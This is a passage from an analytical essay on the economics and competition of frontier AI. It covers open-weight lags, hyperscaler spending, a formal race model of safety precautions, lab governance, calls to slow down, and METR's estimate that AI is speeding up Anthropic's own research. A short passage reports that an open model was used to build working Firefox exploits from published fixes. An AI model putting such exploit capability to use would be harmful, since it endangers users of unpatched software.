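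Lambert expects every wealthy nation to see AI as a source of influence. He thinks open models are probably the only way for countries without a frontier developer to start their own AI industry. Many of these countries would then be building on Chinese technology.

#### When openness pays

Companies can change their minds about openness, and *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of when they will. In its model, a developer sells to a deployer, a company that adapts the AI for its own users, such as the company behind the programming tool Cursor. A rival developer arrives later. The first developer sets a fee and decides how much to disclose. Disclosure makes its AI easier to adapt, so the deployer uses it more, but the deployer can also reuse some of what it was given when it switches to the rival. However, a deployer that uses one model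 for a long time learns its quirks, which makes switching harder.

The best strategy depends on how much the deployer learns from experience:

- If it learns little, the developer discloses everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. Xu and colleagues call this "Harvest".
- If it learns more, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile. The developer still charges a high fee but discloses less, to make the rival harder to adopt ("Defend").
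- If it learns a great deal, the developer charges a low fee and discloses more again, though not everything. Heavy early use then ties the customer to its model ("Dominate").

Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. A law that required full openness could backfire in the third case. The developer would no longer expect to keep the customer, so it would raise its fee immediately, and the deployer might adapt the AI less than before.

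The theory fits partial disclosure better than a full release of weights. Once anyone can download a model, other cloud companies can run it for less than the developer charges, unless the licence forbids it. This makes "Harvest" difficult for a company like DeepSeek. But the theory may explain why a company might open one model and close the next without changing its principles.

Developers have changed their release policies several times. Meta gave away its Llama models until 2025, then introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. Baidu moved from closed to open releases after DeepSeek's success, and OpenAI released open-weight models while keeping its best ones closed. In April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was also moving towards closed releases. If Alibaba, the largest supplier of open models, charged for its best models and gave away only the rest, many developers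 would still have good models to build on, but not the best ones.

A lack of money may force other developers to follow. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute, attributes the industry's weak profits to a strategy that relies on future income. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert, who supports open models, expected Chinese open-weight developers to be the first to have trouble getting funding, perhaps before the end of the year. He expected the effect on their models to appear three to nine months later.

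### Being able to build it and being first

Cheap access to last year's capability doesn't put a developer in a position to reach next year's first. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a follower knows all the same methods but has a tenth of the chips. The follower reaches every level exactly a year late. If distillation makes its training three times as efficient, the delay is

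log(10 ÷ 3) ÷ log(10) ≈ 0.52 years,

or about six months. (On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models have been four months behind on average in 2026.) Better algorithms don't shorten the delay as long as both sides have them, because the leader puts its savings into a more capable model. The view that many developers will be *able* to build transformative AI is thus compatible with the view that one of a few large companies will build it first.

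Azoulay and colleagues predict a concentrated market, though they accept that secrecy and patents won't keep newcomers out for long. Competitors understood the technology behind Google's search engine and Amazon's shop but lacked the other resources needed to compete. In AI, these include computers, private data, and the ability to serve millions of users. Newcomers could end up building applications on a few firms' models, much as developers build apps for smartphones.

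User data might give closed models an advantage over open ones. Goldstein and Salib consider it nearly irrelevant now that models learn by attempting practice tasks. But Interconnects suggests that developers will increasingly train AI agents on the real work that customers give them, which would favour the closed models that professionals use every day. It is too early to tell which view is right. If Interconnects is right, open models could fall behind on professional work even if they keep up on public tests.

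The best reply to the objection is that being first may matter less than it seems. No developer can transform the economy alone, because hospitals, factories and governments have to reorganise around the technology. Reorganising around electricity took decades. If reorganising around AI takes ten years, a developer that finishes six months after the first will miss little of that period.

Many tasks also don't need the strongest model. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that using frontier AI for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and that alternatives could cost up to 50 times less. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing to replace giant general models with thousands of specialised ones, to which small developers could contribute.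 "Judge" programs would assess what each model does well, and "routers" would send each request to a suitable one. Most of the paper's authors work for Martian, which develops such routers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

This reply is strong for ordinary economic change but weak for research. A developer whose AI can do AI research can use it in-house the same day, without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to reorganise, so six months may be a long time. Lambert partly agrees. He expects open models to matter most for basic science and for the spread of AI outside the richest countries, but thinks the most powerful models will do the most to transform daily life.

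### What many builders would need

Many developers will be able to build transformative AI only if falling costs bring the necessary capability within their reach. If a fixed level of capability is enough to transform the economy, developers will reach it one after another, differing only in how long they take. But if the required level keeps rising, for example because companies need the best AI to compete with others that have it, followers may never reach it.

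This view also depends on leaders continuing to sell access to their strongest models, because competitors can't distil a model they can't use. Without that access, competitors would still learn from employees who leave the leaders and from the news that something is possible, but more slowly.

Open models need continued funding, which could come from sources other than companies seeking cloud customers. Lambert expects governments and other large institutions to fund some open models to avoid depending on a few private firms.

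Finally, governments would have to tolerate the result. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that as training gets more efficient, developers could produce dangerous models on small groups of chips that nobody monitors, and eventually perhaps on a single consumer chip. Officials who take this seriously may try to restrict open models while they still can. Lambert doubts that a ban would work, because another country could train a similar model and release it. That is plausible for models somewhat behind the frontier, which many countries could afford to train, but much less plausible for the strongest ones.

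## Why technology companies keep investing, and what could stop them

Private companies and their investors pay for nearly all frontier AI, and people disagree about whether they will keep paying until somebody builds transformative AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720 billion to $740 billion. If the first general AI system arrives in late 2030, as the median Metaculus forecast has it, investors will have to fund spending on this scale for about four more years.

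Technology companies may also have to spend much more each year. OpenAI and Anthropic can currently expand by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total, reaching about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total does. For them to keep quadrupling their compute each year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. Progress would continue even if spending stayed flat, because companies would keep adding chips to the ones they have.

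### What the companies want

Google is investing partly to defend its search business. Search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 17% and 19% in the previous two quarters. Google said its advertising growth had eased because people were reading AI-written summaries instead of pages of links, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Google produced those summaries with its own Gemini model. It makes sense for a company to damage its main business like this if it expects competitors to do so otherwise. A company with this motive may keep spending even if AI adds little to its profits, to protect the profits it already has.

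Amazon and Microsoft keep investing because customers want to rent their computers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and that customers who buy AI also buy more ordinary storage and computing. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The AI Now Institute considers the cloud companies the most likely winners from AI because every developer's growth brings them business. They can benefit without owning the best model, provided customers keep paying.

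Fear of a rival can also make a company invest in something it doubts. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, cites internal Microsoft emails that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" that an AGI breakthrough was near. His worst case was that OpenAI would leave for Amazon's cloud, criticise Microsoft and then share a major innovation with a competitor. Microsoft invested despite his doubts, which is good evidence that companies will fund AGI research without believing in AGI.

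Some founders believe in superintelligence, or say they do. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that reaching superintelligence too late was the bigger risk. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read Anthropic's share filing as a plan to build AI that improves its successors, together with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Executives at the cloud companies talk differently. Fitzgerald found that nobody said "superintelligence" on Amazon's or Google's third-quarter calls with investors. The executives may have avoided the word because investors were worried about costs.

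Stated beliefs can also serve a commercial purpose. Blakeley (2026) argues in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Big Tech Will Be Scarier Than Ever* that men like Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gain from talking up both the risks and the benefits of their models, because both make the technology sound powerful. This is a reason to give their claims less weight, but it doesn't settle whether the claims are wrong.

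### What a race does to safety

If each company spends because the others do, each also has a reason to skip precautions that would slow it down. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

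Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. A little more precaution helps a team if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. It also lowers the team's chance of winning at a rate of 1/μ, and losing to an equally careful rival costs it e × s. The two effects balance when 1/n = es/μ, so every team chooses

s = μ/(ne),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less precaution.

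If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. The runner-up could win by taking slightly less precaution than s − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. It will let the leader win only if its expected payoff from that, (1 − e)s, is at least as large. A leader with a small lead therefore has to be reckless. If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e).

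The table gives the average risk of disaster when skill matters a good deal (μ = 2) and teams consider losing as bad as a disaster (e = 1).

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving e lowers the risk for five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%, so the risk depends heavily on how much developers mind a rival succeeding. Adding teams generally raises the risk, but if teams know only their own capability and don't much mind losing, an additional team can make the race slightly safer, because the best of many teams tends to be more skilled and has more room to take precautions.

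Real developers test one another's AI models within hours of release, which puts them closer to the last column than the first. But the model behind these columns assumes that one team wins at a single moment, that precautions always slow a team down, and that teams can't make agreements. Customers may also prefer a safer product, which would give a company some reward for being careful.

This model fixes the number of teams and assumes that competing costs them nothing. Naudé and Dimitri changed both assumptions in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), where every team pays for its research whether it wins or not. As a result, only the few strongest teams compete. They also added an intermediate prize, such as profitable AI products that fall short of AGI, and found that it makes it more likely that some team will build AGI. This resembles the current industry, where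 revenue from chatbots and coding tools pays for research on stronger models.

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines how the timing of the race affects the case for regulation. When teams can win soon, those that ignore safety tend to beat the others, which harms society. When winning would take a long time, society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions, and strict safety rules could do harm. The case for slowing a race is therefore stronger for people who expect transformative AI around 2030 than for those who expect it in 2060.

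### Investments that come back as cloud purchases

The cloud companies hedge against losing the race by owning parts of their rivals. In January 2025 staff at the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition agency, published a report on three such partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. In these deals, the cloud company invests, and the developer agrees to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to change clouds, limit other developers' access to compute and engineers, and give investors sensitive information about the developers' technology and business.

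The deals have since grown. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $25 billion in all, and Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to Financial Express. The next table combines Sharma's account of Microsoft's stake in the restructured OpenAI with figures from Anthropic's final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

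| Investor and developer | Stake | What the investor gets back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27% | A share of revenue until 2030 and use of OpenAI's technology until 2032 |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6%, without votes | At least $110 billion of cloud purchases by April 2036 |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4%, without votes | At least $121.3 billion of purchases by July 2033 |

Some of this money is circular, as critics say. Amazon and Google have invested about $51 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to buy at least $231 billion of services from them, whether it uses them or not. But the investments cover less than a quarter of that commitment. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers and other investors, so the arrangement depends on real demand, and the cloud companies' future sales depend on Anthropic's continued growth.

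Technology companies' reported profits also depend on their stakes in AI companies. Between January and September 2026, Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on its stakes in private companies, chiefly Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg. If Anthropic's value fell, Amazon would record losses instead, just as Anthropic's ability to pay for cloud services came into doubt. Sharma wants competition authorities to unwind the cross-holdings, partly so that one company's failure doesn't drag down the others.

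Cloud providers' stakes in Anthropic may also weaken competition. If Anthropic takes $100 of profit from Google by winning over a Gemini customer, Google still has a claim on $13.40 of it through its shares, and it also earns rent on the chips Anthropic uses. Anthropic earns about 44% of its services revenue through the cloud providers' own marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, and pays them a fee. It acknowledges that its partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" and that it may be unable to prevent the resulting conflicts. But without this money Anthropic might never have become a serious competitor to Google, and having two large backers makes it less dependent on either.

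### Who could make them stop

At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so other shareholders can't overrule him. They still influenced him in 2022, when Meta's share price collapsed, partly because of his spending on virtual reality. After an investor publicly demanded cuts, he laid off about 11,000 people and trimmed planned capital spending. Technology companies pay staff partly in shares, so even a founder with full control has to care about the share price. Meta is now considering raising $95 billion by selling new shares, which gives investors more influence than they had when Meta could pay for everything itself.

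OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. A charitable foundation appoints its board. In November 2023 the charity's directors dismissed Altman. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Sharma points to documents showing that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other executives there advised on who should sit on the new board, which is unusual for a minority investor. State officials have constrained OpenAI more effectively. In 2025 it gave up a plan to end the charity's control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

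Anthropic divides power between its founders and a trust. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven co-founders control one special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. That share disappears once fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. It can, however, replace the directors it elected. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

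The trust has had less influence in practice than this suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty shortly before the listing, which left three trust-elected directors and three others, with the chief executive able to break ties. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is also using an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations and governance. In February 2026, the trust also did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally.

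Listing on the stock market gives outsiders more information than control. Anthropic's public shareholders have at most 49.9% of the vote, but they now know what the company owes Amazon and Google. Borrowing could constrain Anthropic more, because lenders expect payment on a fixed date even if the company wants to delay a model for safety reasons. Amodei hopes to issue debt eventually, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). SpaceX also listed in June 2026, and OpenAI may follow in 2027.

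### Whether the money can last

Companies raised their spending plans considerably during 2026. The table gives Fitzgerald's figures, including an estimate for Microsoft in January.

| Company | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more | $170 billion |
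| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Revenue is rising quickly too. In the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, Amazon's rose 39% to $46 billion, and Microsoft's Azure grew 48%. Anthropic took in $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. These figures overlap because the developers pay much of their revenue to the cloud companies.

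A rough calculation shows how much revenue the spending requires. Google says about 65% of its technical investment goes on servers and network equipment, which last about six years, and 35% on data centres, which last 7 to 40. If all four companies spent $730 billion in those proportions, and data centres lasted 20 years on average, the yearly cost of wear would be

0.65 × 730 ÷ 6 + 0.35 × 730 ÷ 20 ≈ $92 billion.

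Six years of spending at that rate would bring the yearly cost to about $550 billion, before electricity, staff or interest. Some of the money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, so AI doesn't have to cover the whole cost. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $118 billion at an annual rate.

Asad Ramzanali made a similar argument in an April 2026 interview, *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026). He compared JPMorgan's forecast of $5 trillion in investment by 2030 with AI revenue in the tens of billions, and concluded that revenue could not catch up in time. He said he might be wrong if businesses adopted AI faster than he expected. So far they have, and revenue at the two leading developers has already passed the tens of billions, although spending has grown as well. None of the 180 senior technology executives at large American companies surveyed in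 mid-2026 planned to cut their AI budgets, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*.

The companies are running short of their own cash. Fortune (2026) recounts that investors used to be reassured that big technology firms, unlike 19th-century railways, paid for construction out of profits. In their latest quarter, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations generated in cash, and only Microsoft covered its own spending. The five issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Bank of America forecasts that hyperscalers could spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

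Investors began to object in the autumn. On 29 October Alphabet lost 13% of its value, about $500 billion, although its cloud revenue had doubled. In the week ending 20 November, companies on the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion, which wiped out the index's gains for the year, according to Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust*. A fund of chipmakers' shares was down 42% from its summer peak. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months.

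Yet in that same week Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and other companies. Investors funded a leading developer even as they sold shares in the companies that build its data centres. No hyperscaler had cut its investment plans by much by the end of October. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion, but blamed late deliveries by suppliers.

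### What a bust would leave behind

Wheeler's *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) warns that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The history of American railways fits this warning. After the panic of 1873, financiers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised bankrupt lines, and by the early 1900s seven groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

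Amazon, Google and Microsoft could survive a slump on income from their older businesses, which independent developers don't have. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before it listed, and the listing added about $107 billion, but the company has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on compute over several years. If its revenue stalled, Anthropic would probably have to renegotiate with Amazon and Google, which already supply it, own shares in it and would be natural buyers of the company. Smaller developers would run out of money much sooner.

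The Indian Express' *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don’t grieve just yet* argues more hopefully that idle data centres could run drug research or climate models at low prices, just as the excess fibre-optic cable that internet companies built in the 1990s later made internet access cheap. It adds that scarcity would push developers towards efficient methods like DeepSeek's. The comparison with fibre suits buildings and power connections better than chips. Fibre stays useful for decades, while companies expect servers to last about six years. Newcomers would therefore have to buy the surplus quickly, when few people would lend to them.

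A bust could also hurt the dominant firms more than Wheeler's railway comparison implies, since they are doing much of the borrowing. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Krugman expects that a burst AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession, with a slow recovery. Even so, a company that does badly in a slump can still gain ground if it outlasts its competitors and has enough money left to buy them.

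### The call to slow down

Companies could also agree to stop. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI research. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him.

In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside tests and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block dangerous training runs. A developer with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will admit evaluators on its own but will slow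 down only if the rest of the industry does. The race model would predict this, because a team that takes extra precautions alone mostly improves its rivals' chances. It is also unclear whether competition law lets companies slow down together.

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves. This is a reasonable worry because fixed costs are a greater burden for smaller companies. If testing and resident evaluators cost $100 million a year, they would add less than 1% to the roughly $12 billion a year Anthropic spends on compute for purposes other than serving customers. The same amount would equal nearly half of Epoch AI's estimate of Zhipu's research compute budget. The leading companies also have a financial reason to welcome a joint slowdown, since each could spend less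 without falling behind.

One reply is that the rules would apply only to frontier developers, so a start-up with an ordinary model would be exempt. The waiting period would also apply first to whoever is ahead. If the leader has a four-month lead and waits three months while its rivals keep working, it could lose most of that lead. If the rivals must also wait when they reach the same point, the leader stays ahead, but they have more time to learn its methods. The charge is more convincing for the power to block training runs, because a newcomer would need permission from officials who had learned most of what they know about AI from the established developers.

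Incumbents also disagree about what would protect them. Hindustan Times' *AI wars*, an opinion article from July, accuses the heads of Microsoft, Apple and Palantir of wanting to restrain OpenAI and Anthropic to protect their own older businesses. Some safety advocates think Anthropic has asked for too little. In the week Anthropic went public, an open letter called for people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, and a former Anthropic researcher joined a protest outside its headquarters to demand a ban on self-improving AI.

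## Whether followers catch up with the leader

Investors can keep many developers in business without keeping them close to the leader. If followers stay a few months behind, many organisations will be able to build transformative AI soon after the first one does, but if the gap widens to years, only one or a few developers will have it during that time.

Most of the evidence compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers sell access but don't release the parameters. This comparison is convenient because outsiders can test both kinds, but it leaves out followers with closed models, such as Meta.

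### How to measure a lag

A follower's lag is the time between the leader reaching a score and the follower reaching it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general capability index, which combines many tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least 153 days behind.

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on how strictly one defines catching up. Scores contain errors, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from resampled test results. It counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model wins in at least 5% of those recalculations. By this generous standard, the average lag from January to late May 2026 was four months. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the average was six months.

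The size of the lag also depends on when it is measured. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measures it on the day a model's weights come out, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. On its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was still the best open model, and the score it had matched was 93 days old. Measuring at release therefore gives the smallest possible lag. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, so its figure includes the wait for the next open model.

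### How far behind open models are

The table gives the main estimates for the best open-weight models.

| Test | Date | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine public tests | Mid-2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private tests | Mid-2026 | 8–10 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
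| Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka's comparison, at release | May 2024 to December 2026 | 2–6 months |

The rise from three months to four on Epoch AI's index is too small to prove much, because estimates for a single model can differ by more than that. One example is DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that V3 was 9.8 months behind, only matching Claude 3 Opus on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The research firm SemiAnalysis used four tests and found V3 about level with GPT-4o, which was seven months old. On Epoch AI's index, V3 beat the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell short only of newer models such as OpenAI's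 o1-preview, released 105 days before V3.

Whether the lag is growing or shrinking depends on the test. On yaroslavvb's measure, it peaked with V3 and has since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months. The early figures on this measure are noisy because it applies today's difficult tests to old models, nearly all of which score badly. The 17 public and private tests in the table suggest instead that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Mozilla also found almost no gap in scores after R1, but a gap of 3.3 percentage points by July 2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

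Extrapolating such trends is risky. Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At those rates, open models would gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075 of a doubling each month and close a 4.4-month lag (4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling) in about 11 months. Dborin's *Prediction* gave 3 December 2026 as the date an open frontier model would arrive. On that day Kimi K3.1 Pro still trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 337 to 368 on the index Raschka uses.

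#### Cyber tasks

Open models are further behind at finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open model at this in October, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found it four to seven months behind. It performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but only about as well as one from November 2025 on longer operations. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, an American government testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

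A model six months behind the leader can still be powerful. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to develop working attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

#### Why private tests show a larger gap

The questions in a public test are on the internet, so a model may have been trained on them. A developer can also keep adjusting its model until its score on a well-known test improves. Private tests make both less likely. The gap between results on the two kinds of test therefore suggests that open-weight developers rely more on public tests, or are less careful about filtering them out of their training data.

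Followers can also buy tasks that prepare their models for tests. Interconnects describes a market in the practice tasks that developers use for training. Leading American developers pay huge sums for new tasks, and followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. If the tasks closely resemble a test in a popular index, the score of a follower's model can rise faster than the model's general ability.

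Part of the gap on private tests may not be real. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. OpenAI has also had some access to FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, which could have raised closed models' scores. I still trust private tests more than public ones for judging who can build transformative AI, because research consists largely of problems that nobody has seen before.

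The lag is even longer for anyone who wants to run a model on modest hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 chips. The best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below.

#### Unreleased models

All these estimates leave out models that developers have not released. By October 2026 Anthropic had finished training at least three such models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If a leader's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, and a follower releases everything immediately, a public lag of four months means a true lag of seven. Followers may also hold models back, but a company that gives its models away to attract customers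 has less reason to wait.

### How often the lead changes hands

Closed developers are much closer to one another. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 on Epoch AI's index in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 passed it by less than 0.2 points in July. The table shows what happened next.

| Date | Model that moved ahead | Developer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
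| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 153.7 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |

The lead changed six times in eleven months, counting Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro held it for 23 days and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 14. Some of these changes may be noise, since the margin of error on each score is several points, but that would itself suggest the leaders were close. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was ahead on the Artificial Analysis index by June 2026, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led on Raschka's version in December.

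Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, just below what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. Meta was therefore closer to the front than the open-weight developers were. Interconnects counts only four substantial sellers of closed models, but there are far more developers of open ones. There seems to be a small leading group, with a larger group some months behind it.

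Frequent changes of leader are evidence against the view that one developer will pull far ahead, but most of them happened when AI was doing much less of the research than it does now. If the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research has only recently become strong, released models would be among the last places where its effects appeared.

### How much AI speeds up research

The best evidence on the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

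Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the calculation behind this. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons why the doubling may be an overestimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. However, METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next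 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the causes of the speed-up in Anthropic's AI development would give others a roadmap for going faster. This suggests Anthropic thinks its rivals could copy at least some of what it does.

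Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from no AI involvement at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. Claude "leads" at level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, meaning that AI did at least large parts of it under close direction, but none had reached level 5.

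The 26% figure measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude led many routine tasks while people still made all the important decisions, the share could rise a lot without much effect on the next model. Anthropic also rated itself, mostly from internal messages and documents.

#### From faster models to faster researchers

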